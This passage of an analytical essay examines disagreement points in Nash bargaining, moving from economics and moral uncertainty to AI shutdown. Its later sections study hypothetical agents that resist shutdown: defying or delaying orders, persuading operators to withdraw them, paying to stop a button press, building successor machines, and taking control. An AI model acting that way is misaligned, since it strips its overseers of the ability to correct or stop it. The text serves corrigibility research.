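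It is not always clear what "doing nothing" means. For someone driving a car, it could mean continuing along the road or letting go of the wheel. Economists have questioned whether the present situation and the result of a failed negotiation should be the same point. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the outcome depend on both and drops Nash's symmetry axiom. The result is a class of solutions with no simple formula.

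Garrabrant suggests that the zero should represent an achievable default world, so that some option leaves every member at zero or above. Alice and Bob's anti-utopia point is not achievable, since neither city gives them exactly 2 and 1, but both cities give them at least that much. Requiring some option to leave every member at zero or above rules out zeros that are too high but permits many that are very low. Garrabrant thinks an account of the boundaries between people might help to choose among the remaining zeros, but offers this only as a hint. Using boundaries to set the default would require knowing what belongs to each member before the bargaining starts.

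### Stalling and walking out

In a real negotiation, the parties can fail to agree because they go on arguing or because one of them leaves and does something else. These two kinds of failure affect the bargain differently.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which two people take turns making offers. In one model they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because negotiations might break down. As these pressures become negligible, the result in both models approaches Nash's solution, provided one chooses the right disagreement point for each.

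Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways to fail. In an *impasse*, the two sides go on refusing each other's offers for ever. In a *breakdown*, some outside event ends the talks. The third way is for someone to leave and take an *outside option*, the best thing available elsewhere. If impatience is the main pressure to settle, the disagreement point is what each side gets from an impasse. If the risk of breakdown matters more, it is what they get after a breakdown. When both matter, it lies in between. A bargainer who would get *b* after a breakdown has a disagreement utility of

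$$\frac{\lambda b}{\lambda+\rho},$$

where λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur, ρ is the bargainer's rate of impatience, and an impasse is worth zero. If the two rates are equal, a breakdown payoff of 30 gives a disagreement utility of 15.

An outside option works differently. It has no effect unless it is better than what the bargainer would have received anyway, because otherwise a threat to leave is not believable. If it is better for one side, that side gets exactly the value of its outside option and the other gets the rest. Suppose two people with equal weights divide $100, an impasse gives them nothing, and the first has an alternative elsewhere:

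| First person's alternative | Division if it is the disagreement utility | Division if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| $30 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| $60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the prediction in the last column performed well compared with the more conventional one in the middle column.

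The distinction also affects which outcomes score zero. If $60 is the first person's disagreement utility, a division of 60 and 40 scores zero because the first person gains nothing. If $60 is an outside option and the disagreement point is an impasse where both get nothing, the same division scores 60 × 40 = 2,400, even though the first person is no better off than they would be elsewhere.

In these models, each side can refuse offers and, in some of them, leave. Members of a single agent usually cannot leave, so their disagreement seems closer to an impasse than to a departure. For example, someone who cannot decide between writing and sleeping may spend the evening doing neither. The alternating-offers result covers only two bargainers. With three or more, the same kind of model can have many equilibria, and it does not single out Nash's solution unless we restrict the strategies the bargainers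 can use.

### Threats

So far, the bargainers have taken the disagreement point as given. In Nash's 1953 theory, they choose it. Each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then divide the gains over that point according to Nash's solution. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

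If utility can pass freely between the two sides and their weights are equal, the formula for the twelve hours implies that a bargainer benefits as much from lowering the other side's disagreement utility as from raising its own. A bargainer therefore gains by threatening anything that would hurt the other side more than itself.

Suppose Carol and Dan divide $100 as before, but Carol can now destroy $40 of Dan's savings at a cost to herself of $10. Committing to that threat changes the disagreement point from 0 and 0 to −10 and −40, and raises her share from $50 to $65. Dan keeps his savings because they reach an agreement, but he gets $15 less of the $100. He also loses some of the product's protection against getting nothing, because a deal that gives him none of the $100 now counts as a gain of 40 over his disagreement point.

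The theory depends on the threats being binding. If Carol could change her mind after the talks failed, she would not spend $10 to hurt Dan, and he could ignore the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that the economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of how hard such commitments are to make in practice.

Diffractor makes a similar complaint in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* about the *CoCo value*, which divides money by the same logic. Under this rule, someone who gains an option that costs them nothing to use, and that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. The rule therefore rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

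Setting each member's zero at what it could secure alone, whatever the others did, can strengthen threats rather than exclude them. Carol can guarantee herself 0, since nobody can hurt her, but Dan can guarantee only −40, since she might destroy his savings. Measured from these zeros, Carol gets $70, because they include the harm she could do to Dan but not the $10 it would cost her.

Diffractor prefers a disagreement point that is an equilibrium of the game the two sides would play without an agreement, where each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. Carol would then leave Dan's savings alone, and they would split the $100 equally.

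| Disagreement point | Carol's and Dan's zeros | Division of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding threats | −10 and −40 | 65 and 35 |
| What each can secure alone | 0 and −40 | 70 and 30 |
| Equilibrium | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

Diffractor would let the two sides coordinate their fallback actions by a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. The resulting equilibria are easier to compute than ordinary ones, but there may be many, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. If Carol lost nothing by destroying Dan's savings, both destroying them and leaving them alone would be equilibria. The other unsolved problem arises with more than two people, because what a group could achieve by itself depends on whether everyone else cooperates, fights or splits into groups of their own.

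The proposal also gives up the seemingly harmless principle that having more options should never make anyone worse off. Diffractor illustrates why with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

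One commenter replied that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of never using it, and would be right to do so if that made the opponent swerve. On this view, threats that would hurt the threatener if carried out are not absurd, and excluding them assumes the conclusion. The commenter also pointed out that setting the zero point at the equilibrium gives people a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium in their favour.

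The commenter suggested that the zero should reflect what really happens when bargaining fails. But nobody sees what would have happened in a conflict that was avoided. The suggestion could work if negotiations sometimes failed, so that the parties could learn from those cases. For subagents within a single agent, this would require the agent to sometimes actually fall apart.

### Giving each member a share

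Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to Nash bargaining comes from a case with two decisions. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which gives far more weight to the donation, and commonsense morality, which gives far more weight to the killing. Letting two people die and donating to reduce extinction risk scores 9 under both theories, on scales where the best combination scores 10 and the disagreement point is at −10.

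If Jenny treats this as a single choice, that compromise wins, with a gain of 19 for each theory. If she makes the two choices separately, with the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point each time, Proposition 1 implies that she should toss a coin for each, and each theory's expected gain is only 10 on the same scale. Letting two people die counts as a zero for utilitarianism when Jenny considers it separately, but it is part of a plan that gives utilitarianism nearly its largest possible gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny could avoid it by planning her whole life as a single choice, but nobody can do that, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of choices is arbitrary.

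They also object to how Nash bargaining handles splitting. Someone unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare may want to divide the money between them. If the theories behind both causes value money linearly, Nash bargaining can recommend this, but a weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores equally well because the expected gains are the same. Most people who want to split their donations would not accept the coin toss as a substitute.

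The 2019 version of the paper tentatively concluded that Nash bargaining was inferior to at least one form of the weighted sum, the form that first puts the theories on a common scale by comparing how widely their values are spread. The published 2024 version finds bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the bargaining approach with a different disagreement point. They picture a market in which each theory owns a share of the person's resources, in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome when each theory spends its own share as it likes. Confidence determines only the shares, and the exponents in the Nash product are equal, so confidence in a theory isn't counted twice.

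If Jane is torn between giving to a deworming charity and giving to soup kitchens, neither theory can offer the other anything, and she divides her money in proportion to her confidence. In another case, she is evenly split between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. Left alone, one half of her money would fund fertility treatment and the other half contraception, and the two would cancel out. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she spends on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories' utilities are

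$$10f-10c+3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f+10c+3m.$$

Both are zero at the disagreement point. Spending everything on nets gives each theory a gain of 3, which is the Nash solution.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of small worlds by defining a person's options as the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should, and she gets the compromise. Nobody can decide on a plan for their entire life, so the theory does not require one. This limit is reasonable for people, but an agent with a longer planning horizon could have different zeros.

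The market picture gives the disagreement point a clearer meaning than it had in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, but it assumes that each theory owns a share. Someone who doubts that confidence in a theory entitles it to money will also doubt this placement of the zero. The market picture also works best when there is something to divide. For a choice between indivisible options, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket, which makes the disagreement point a random dictator again.

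Their test case is a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. Under the lottery, a person with 10 per cent confidence in a theory that favours pushing him would have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, then take the action it would most probably have selected. This keeps George safe, but the theory held with 10 per cent confidence gets nothing.

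## Whether shutdown gives a member nothing

When someone orders a composite agent to shut down, the position of the disagreement point can decide whether the agent obeys. The argument that a product rule makes it resist has three premises:

1. The agent chooses the available option with the largest product of its members' gains.
2. Shutting down leaves at least one member exactly at its disagreement utility.
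3. Some other available option gives every member a gain.

If all three are true, shutting down scores zero and some other option scores more, so the agent never chooses certain shutdown. It may still choose a lottery in which shutdown is one possible result, or leave its off switch alone and accept the risk that someone will use it. The expected-gains rule penalises such a risk mildly, whereas the Kelly rule may give an option that carries it a score of zero.

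The argument is valid, but its premises may be false. Premise 1 is an assumption about how the agent works, and it would be false of an agent that added its members' utilities. Whether the other two premises are true depends on where the disagreement point lies and on what else the agent can do.

### Obeying or defying an order

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted members. The task member wants the agent to finish its current job, and the approval member wants the agent's operators to be pleased with it. The operators order the agent to shut down, and the members' utilities are as follows:

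| | Obey | Defy |
|---|---|---|
| Task member | 0 | 8 |
| Approval member | 6 | 1 |

If the agent obeys with probability *q*, the task member expects 8(1 − *q*) and the approval member expects 1 + 5*q*. Under the expected-gains rule, the agent maximises

$$\big(8(1-q)-d_1\big)\,\big(1+5q-d_2\big),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the disagreement utilities of the task member and the approval member. Setting the slope to zero gives

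$$q = 0.4-\frac{d_1}{16}+\frac{d_2}{10},$$

and if this comes to more than 1, the agent always obeys. Five disagreement points give very different results:

| Disagreement point | Task member | Approval member | Chance of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's worst outcome | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Obeying | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Defying | 8 | 1 | 0% |
| Open conflict | −4 | −3 | 35% |
| Loss of all earlier work | −10 | 1 | 100% |

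In an open conflict, the members obstruct each other so badly that both do worse than under either option. In the last row, the operators respond to a deadlock by wiping the agent and discarding all its work, which the task member values much less than a shutdown.

The argument works as intended only in the first row. There, the task member gains nothing if the agent obeys, while a coin toss gives both members an expected gain, so the agent tosses the coin. If obeying is the disagreement point, premise 2 is still true, but premise 3 is false because no option makes both members better off than obeying does. If defying is the disagreement point, shutting down with certainty would leave the task member 8 below what it would get without an agreement, so the rule excludes that option before multiplying the gains.

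Shutdown is no longer a zero outcome in the last two rows, but the agent always obeys in only one of them, so making premise 2 false is not enough to make an agent obedient. If the task member's disagreement utility in the first row is lowered from 0 to −1, every member gains from shutdown, but the chance of obeying rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent when this utility is −8. The condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive for one option to win outright gives the same threshold.

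Changing the weights can make obedience more likely in the first row, but never certain. When each member's zero is its worst outcome, the probability that the agent obeys equals the approval member's weight. If that weight is 99/100, the agent obeys 99 orders in 100 on average, but a corrigible agent has to obey all of them.

### Why an efficient default stands

The agent always obeys when obeying is the disagreement point. This may seem odd, because neither member gains anything from obeying, so it scores zero, which is supposed to be the worst possible score.

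Obeying is the only eligible option, because no member may fall below its disagreement utility. Defying would lower the approval member's utility from 6 to 1, and even a small chance of defying would lower it slightly below 6. The agent therefore obeys, even though obeying has a score of zero.

The same reasoning applies to any Pareto-optimal default, because every option that some member prefers to it puts another member below its disagreement utility. The result doesn't depend on the weights or on how much a member would gain. The agent would still obey if defying were worth eight million to the task member instead of eight.

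This suggests that making shutdown an agent's default would make it obedient, but whether shutdown is efficient depends on the other options. Suppose the agent could persuade its operators to withdraw the order, and that this would be worth 8 to the task member and 7 to the approval member. Measured from obeying, the gains are 8 and 1, so premise 3 is true again and the agent persuades the operators. It never defies an order, but it is not corrigible, because it influences whether it receives one.

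A designer also cannot make shutdown the default just by writing it into the formula if the members can in fact block each other. An agent that keeps working until its members agree to stop will defy shutdown when they disagree. Defying is efficient too, so it would be as stable a default as shutdown.

### Delay as a compromise

If each member's zero is set at its worst outcome, obeying and defying both score zero. Premise 3 can then be true only if a mixture of the two or a third option is available.

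If the agent can use lotteries, the coin toss gives expected gains of 4 and 2.5, for a product of 10. If it can't use lotteries but can delay the shutdown until it has finished part of the job, delaying gives the task member a gain of 4 and the approval member a gain of 2, for a product of 8. The agent then chooses the delay over both obeying and defying. It would do so even if the approval member had nearly all the weight, and even if the delay gave each member a gain of only 0.01.

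When both the toss and the delay are available, an agent that follows the expected-gains rule picks the toss, which is as good as the delay for the task member and better for the approval member. An agent that follows the expected-product rule picks the delay, because both results of the toss have a product of zero.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) treats the preference for a coin toss as a defect because it breaks the axioms of expected utility. Peitler argues that part of a toss's appeal comes from things a theory of bargaining should set aside. For instance, people may care about how a decision is reached as well as the result, and someone who loses a public toss may feel better treated than someone who loses without one. To exclude this, Peitler asks us to imagine that the toss is secret.

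Publicly tossing a coin over a shutdown order would probably make things worse, since operators are unlikely to be pleased. Suppose the approval member loses 1 unit when operators see the toss, whichever way the coin lands. The highest product the agent can then get with a weighted coin is 6.4, so it chooses the delay instead.

Peitler recommends *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales each member's utility so that disagreement is 0 and its best available outcome is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. Here obeying scores 0 + 1 and defying scores 1 + 0, while delaying scores 4/8 + 2/5, or 0.9, which is less than either. The agent is indifferent between obeying and defying, so this rule does not guarantee obedience. But it gives the agent no reason to delay, and a small increase in the approval member's weight would make obeying the best option.

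### One order or a whole policy

So far, the members have bargained after the shutdown order arrives. If they instead agreed beforehand on a policy for what the agent does with and without an order, the task member might accept shutdown in some cases in return for what it gets in others.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operators order a shutdown. If they don't, the agent does its ordinary work, which is worth 8 to the task member and 4 to the approval member. If the members cannot agree on a policy, the agent does nothing useful in either case, and they get 0 and 1. With the earlier utilities for obeying and defying, the expected gains are as follows:

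| Policy if ordered to shut down | Task member's gain | Approval member's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 7.2 | 3.2 | 23.0 |
| Toss a coin | 7.6 | 2.95 | 22.4 |
| Always defy | 8 | 2.7 | 21.6 |

The best policy is now to obey every time. Premise 2 does not hold for this policy, because the task member still expects 90 per cent of what it would get if the agent always defied. Giving up the other 10 per cent raises the approval member's gain by almost a fifth.

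Garrabrant's married couple reasons the same way, and the task member here is in Bob's position. Because the task member does very well when no shutdown order comes, the approval member gets its way when one does.

The bargain can also lead the agent to defy a shutdown order. If ordinary work were worth 4 to the task member and 6 to the approval member, always obeying would score 3.6 × 5 = 18 and always defying would score 4.4 × 4.5 = 19.8. The approval member would then do well in ordinary times, and the agent would do what the task member preferred when the order came.

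Even in the favourable case, the result depends on what the members would lose by failing to agree. Suppose the agent would do its ordinary work anyway, and the members are bargaining only over its response to an order. If we set each member's zero at its payoff under its worst available policy, the zeros rise to 7.2 and 3.7. Subtracting them removes everything the members get from ordinary work, and the best policy is again to toss a coin. The task member gives way only if its gains from ordinary work also depend on reaching an agreement.

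### Keeping the bargain

Once the shutdown order arrives, the task member gains nothing more by obeying. An agent that rescored its options at that point would go back to tossing a coin or delaying. A policy of obeying therefore works only for an agent that carries out its earlier plan, as Garrabrant's updateless couple does when it moves to Atlanta.

Garrabrant extends the idea to fallback plans that nobody made. Suppose the couple had decided on California without considering a fallback, and the offer then fell through. They could work out which other city they would have chosen and go there. By the same reasoning, an agent that had never considered a shutdown order could obey one because its members would have agreed to obey it.

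Such a reconstruction depends on how likely the order would have seemed. In the favourable case above, the members would plan to obey every time if the chance of an order were below about 29 per cent, but only 70 per cent of the time if it were 50 per cent. An agent that overestimated the chance beforehand, or misremembered it, would reach the wrong answer.

There is some reason to expect members to bargain away their vetoes in advance, as John and David do over pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*. The essay was partly prompted by Thornley's proposal to make the shutdown problem tractable by using incomplete preferences, of the kind that vetoes produce. If the essay is right, a safety measure that relies on the vetoes may not last. But the bargaining could also support obedience if it led to a contract under which the task member gives way.

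The result also depends on whether the task member counts its gains across all cases. If it cares about the total amount of work done, ordinary weeks can make up for a shutdown. But the wish to keep running may be more like the wish to play a video game, which isn't satisfied by playing in some other situation. The task member would then have to be split into two members, one for the case without a shutdown order, with 90 per cent of the original weight, and one for the case with an order, with 10 per cent. The second member gains nothing if the agent always obeys, so that policy scores zero. With the figures in the table, the best policy is to obey only 42 per cent of the time.

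### The cost of deciding separately

The product rule itself causes the mismatch between the plan and the decision on the day. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum.

Peitler explains conditions of this kind through an arbitrator who does not yet know which options will be available and plans a solution for each possibility. Averaging the planned solutions should give the same result as averaging the possible sets of options and solving the resulting problem. Nash's solution does not meet this requirement, because members can trade a loss in one case for a gain in another only if they bargain over both together.

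*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* adapts the condition to utilities without a common unit. Replacing Nash's independence axiom with the adapted condition, while keeping his other axioms, gives relative utilitarianism as the solution.

The problem of small worlds, which Jenny met when she made her two decisions separately, is a similar failure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory should satisfy *small-world consistency*, meaning that its recommendations should stay much the same however we divide life into smaller decisions. The Nash product fails this requirement, but a weighted sum avoids the problem, provided every member values each decision independently of the others.

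An agent that bargains over shutdown orders one at a time could therefore disobey half of them, while an agent with the same members, weights and utilities that bargains over orders and ordinary work together could obey them all. An operator could not predict this difference from the members' preferences alone.

When members bargain over several matters together, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that each matter tends to go to the member for which it is especially important compared with everything else at stake. This explains the result in the table, because the response to an order accounts for a tenth of the task member's possible gain and a larger share of the approval member's. The finding also suggests that whole-policy bargaining is least reliable when a single shutdown order threatens nearly everything the task member hopes to achieve, since little would be left to compensate it. That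 is also when people would most want the bargaining to work.

### An ordinary maximiser

Agents without subagents can also resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. Even a slight preference is enough, because the theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to the interference itself.

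The theorem does not cover every composite agent. It also assumes monotonicity, which means that shifting probability towards an outcome the agent likes at least as much never makes a lottery worse. Our agent violates this when each member's worst outcome is set as its zero. Obeying and defying then both score zero, so shifting probability between them should not change the score. But a 50 per cent chance of obeying scores 10, while a 90 per cent chance scores only 3.6.

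An agent can escape the theorem and still be unsafe. Suppose the same utilities apply to being switched off and staying on, and the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone. If interfering with the button would raise the chance to 60 per cent, the product would rise from 3.6 to 9.6, so the agent would interfere. If the chance started at 90 per cent, the agent would try to lower it. It leaves the button alone only when it cannot bring the chance closer to one half.

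Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request can change the agent's expectations, because it is evidence that something may be going wrong. This also applies to a composite agent. Suppose the order convinces the task member that carrying on has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −20. Defying is then worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4 to it, so both members prefer to obey and have nothing to bargain over. Thorstad's objection depends on the agent caring about the disaster, though, because the order would not change the mind of a task member that wanted its job finished whatever the consequences.

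An ordinary maximiser will also accept a risk of shutdown if resisting would lose it too much reward. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a fixed reward at each step until someone shuts it down. The agent can instead take control, which always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown but carries a one-time penalty. Suppose each step brings one unit of reward and the agent values each later step at 99 per cent of the one before. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 units and taking control is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the agent takes control only if the penalty is less than about 49 units. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent, the limit falls to about 8 units. At 0.01 per cent, taking control isn't worthwhile even with no penalty, because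 the agent earns nothing during the step it spends taking control.

If each member of a composite agent earns one unit per step while the agent runs and nothing afterwards, an agent following the expected-gains rule makes exactly the same choices in this model as an ordinary maximiser with that reward. This holds even when the operators are certain to switch the agent off for good. Obeying is then worth zero to the ordinary maximiser too, and it will give up anything short of its whole future reward to stay on. The product rule therefore adds no further resistance to shutdown when all the members want the same thing.

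Using a product instead of a sum makes a difference when the members disagree. Suppose the agent made up of the task member and the approval member maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, taken at face value. It would obey whenever the task member's weight was below 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Moving the disagreement point would have no effect, since that changes every option's total by the same amount. The agent would never choose the delay, because either obeying or defying would always have a higher sum.

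| Task member's weight | Weighted sum | Product, lotteries allowed | Product, no lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Obey | Obey 99% of the time | Delay |
| 30% | Obey | Obey 70% of the time | Delay |
| 50% | Defy | Obey 50% of the time | Delay |
| 90% | Defy | Obey 10% of the time | Delay |

Both product columns set each member's zero at its worst outcome. In the top two rows, the product rule makes the agent less obedient than the sum does, because it protects a task member that the sum would overrule. In the bottom two, it protects the approval member in the same way, which makes the agent somewhat more obedient.

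The zero therefore gives a veto to any member that would otherwise get nothing, including one that wants the agent to shut down. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* examines a design that relies on this veto, in which one member's utility is zero whenever the agent fails to shut down on command.

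## Adding a member that wants shutdown when the button is pressed

A designer could combine a member that pursues the agent's task with one that wants shutdown only after someone presses a button. Until then, the second member's utility is the same whatever the agent does. After the press, its utility is zero unless the agent shuts down. The agent's aversion to zero outcomes, which might otherwise have made it resist shutdown, then gives it a reason to shut down.

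A.H. tried this idea on a small model in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, posted in January 2024. The agent obeys the button, but it usually has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it.

### Making disobedience the zero outcome

In the model, the agent takes an action, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The task member's utility depends on both actions but not on the button. The shutdown member's utility depends only on the button and the second action:

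| | Agent shuts down | Agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | $c_H$ | $c_L$ |
| Nobody presses it | $c_M$ | $c_M$ |

All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected product of the two members' utilities. After a press, the shutdown member's utility is $c_H$ if the agent shuts down and $c_L$ if it carries on. A.H. sets $c_L$ to zero and $c_H$ above zero so that the agent shuts down. Suppose $c_H$ is 1, and the task member values carrying on at 0.8 and shutting down at 0.2 because some work is already done. Shutting down then scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and carrying on scores 0.8 × 0 = 0. A more valuable task or a larger weight for the task member would not change this.

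The design works only if the task member gets more than zero utility from shutdown. If it gets exactly zero, obeying scores zero because of the task member and carrying on scores zero because of the shutdown member, so the agent has no reason to obey. A.H. assumes that this never happens but admits that the assumption is undesirable, since the task member's utility is supposed to represent whatever goal the designers want to try out.

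Adding a small offset to the task member's utility would satisfy the condition. With an offset of 0.01, obeying scores 0.01 and carrying on still scores zero, so the agent obeys. However, a score this low gives the agent a strong reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

### A reason to influence the button

When the agent chooses its first action, it does not yet know whether anyone will press the button. If the chance of a press is *p*, its expected score is

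$$p\,v_P+(1-p)\,v_N,$$

where $v_P$ is the score if someone presses the button and the agent obeys, and $v_N$ is the score if nobody does. With the figures above, $v_P$ is 0.2 and $v_N$ is 0.8 × $c_M$.

Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone. By giving up a tenth of the task member's utility, the agent can lower the chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Its choice depends on $c_M$, the shutdown member's utility when nobody presses the button:

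| $c_M$ | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 | **0.342** | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.200** | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.083 | **0.169** |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where both branches have the same score. In the top row, it would give up as much as 21 per cent of the task member's utility to prevent a press. A.H. shows that whenever the two scores differ, we can describe an action that makes the task go worse but shifts the chance of a press enough to raise the expected score.

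A designer could choose $c_M$ to make the scores with and without a press equal, but they would become unequal if the agent found a way to make its work more valuable. If the work became worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, the score without a press would rise from 0.2 to 0.225. The agent would then give up as much as 4.5 per cent of the task member's utility to reduce the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. If shutdown were worth only 0.01 to the task member, as with the small offset, and $c_M$ were 0.5, the agent would give up as much as 43 per cent for the same reduction.

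The model has another loophole, because the shutdown member's utility does not depend on the first action. Suppose the agent begins by building a second machine that will continue the task after the agent shuts down. Shutdown might then be worth 0.7 to the task member instead of 0.2, and the shutdown member would still get its full utility of 1. Pressing the button would shut down the agent without stopping the work.

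### The dilemma of 2015

A.H. traces the problem to a three-way choice in the paper by Soares and colleagues. In their model, which has no bargaining, the agent pursues its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. They prove in two theorems that the agent will make sacrifices to prevent a press if the reward is low enough, and to cause one if the reward is high enough.

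Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50 per cent, and the agent can give up 1 to rule out a press. If the reward for shutting down after a press is 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and preventing a press is worth 9. If the reward is 15, the agent would like someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it.

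The remaining possibility is to set the reward at exactly 10. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent's prospects may change later. The agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it wins a lottery, because ordinary operation becomes worth more than the reward, and a reason to seek shutdown if its work goes badly.

They therefore examine *utility indifference*, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. It recalculates the reward for every first action so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then never gives up utility just to change the chance of a press, but two problems remain.

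One problem is that the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its machines under control. If it writes software for construction machinery, for example, it will not go to any trouble to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. The reward compensates the agent for any resulting harm to its shutdown goal.

The other problem with utility indifference is that the agent may use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected utility without a press is 10. Utility indifference gives it the same amount when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

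### Averaging before multiplying

A.H. calls the model Nash bargaining, but it follows the expected-product rule. Nash's own rule averages before it multiplies, and this makes two differences.

First, making disobedience worth zero to the shutdown member no longer guarantees that the agent will plan to obey. Suppose $c_M$ is 1 and $c_H$ is 0.2, so the shutdown member much prefers that nobody press the button. The task member still gets 0.8 from carrying on and 0.2 from shutdown, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. If the agent plans to obey, the task member expects 0.5 and the shutdown member expects 0.6, for a product of 0.30. If it plans to carry on after a press, they expect 0.8 and 0.5, for a product of 0.40. The shutdown member's expectation stays above zero under this second plan because it still gets utility when nobody presses the button. An agent that sticks to its plan therefore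 disobeys, while one that rescores its options after the press obeys. In the earlier case, where ordinary work compensated the task member for shutdown, sticking to the plan led the agent to obey.

The second difference is that giving both branches the same score no longer makes the agent leave the button alone. In the middle row of the table, where $c_M$ is 0.25 and $c_H$ is 1, Nash's rule gives an agent that obeys the score

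$$(0.8-0.6p)(0.25+0.75p)=0.2+0.45\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is highest when the chance of a press is 50 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the agent would give up as much as 23 per cent of the task member's utility to raise it to 50.

A.H. suggests that Nash bargaining may fail because it makes the composite agent an ordinary utility maximiser, and wonders whether another bargaining solution, such as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, would do better. But unlike the expected-product rule, Nash's rule does not make the agent an ordinary utility maximiser, and the agent still has a reason to influence the button.

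### Two members with opposite assumptions

A.H. was responding to Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), which also uses a task member and a shutdown member. If either member vetoes the plan at any step, the agent takes a default action. The proposal's distinctive feature is that the task member plans as though the button will certainly stay unpressed, while the shutdown member plans as though someone will certainly press it.

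Each member also plans as though nothing in the world could affect the button. This is different from learning that the button is unpressed. In the coin example, if the agent has built the arm and learns that the button is unpressed, it can infer that the coin landed heads. Setting the button to "unpressed" from outside doesn't change the coin's chance of landing tails. The agent then expects 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build it.

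Wentworth and Lorell expect the members to make a bet in which the task member controls the agent if nobody presses the button and the shutdown member controls it if someone does. Both should welcome this bet, because each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible.

The members can agree on a first action only if both consider it at least as good as the default. A successor that ignored the button would presumably be worse than the default for the shutdown member, so that member would veto creating it. This closes A.H.'s loophole, provided the shutdown member's utility takes successors into account.

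Wentworth and Lorell do not specify how the members bargain, but suppose the agent maximizes the Nash product of their utilities. Suppose also that the default is worth zero to both, ordinary work is worth 0.8 to the task member with the button fixed as unpressed, and shutdown is worth 1 to the shutdown member with the button fixed as pressed. The product is then 0.8. Giving up a tenth of the task member's utility to prevent a press would lower it to 0.72, with no offsetting gain, because the product does not depend on the real chance of a press.

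The Kelly rule also gives each possible outcome its own party, but it uses the outcomes' probabilities as exponents, so an agent can raise its score by making a favourable outcome more likely. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the exponents would be fixed bargaining weights, which the agent cannot change by influencing the button.

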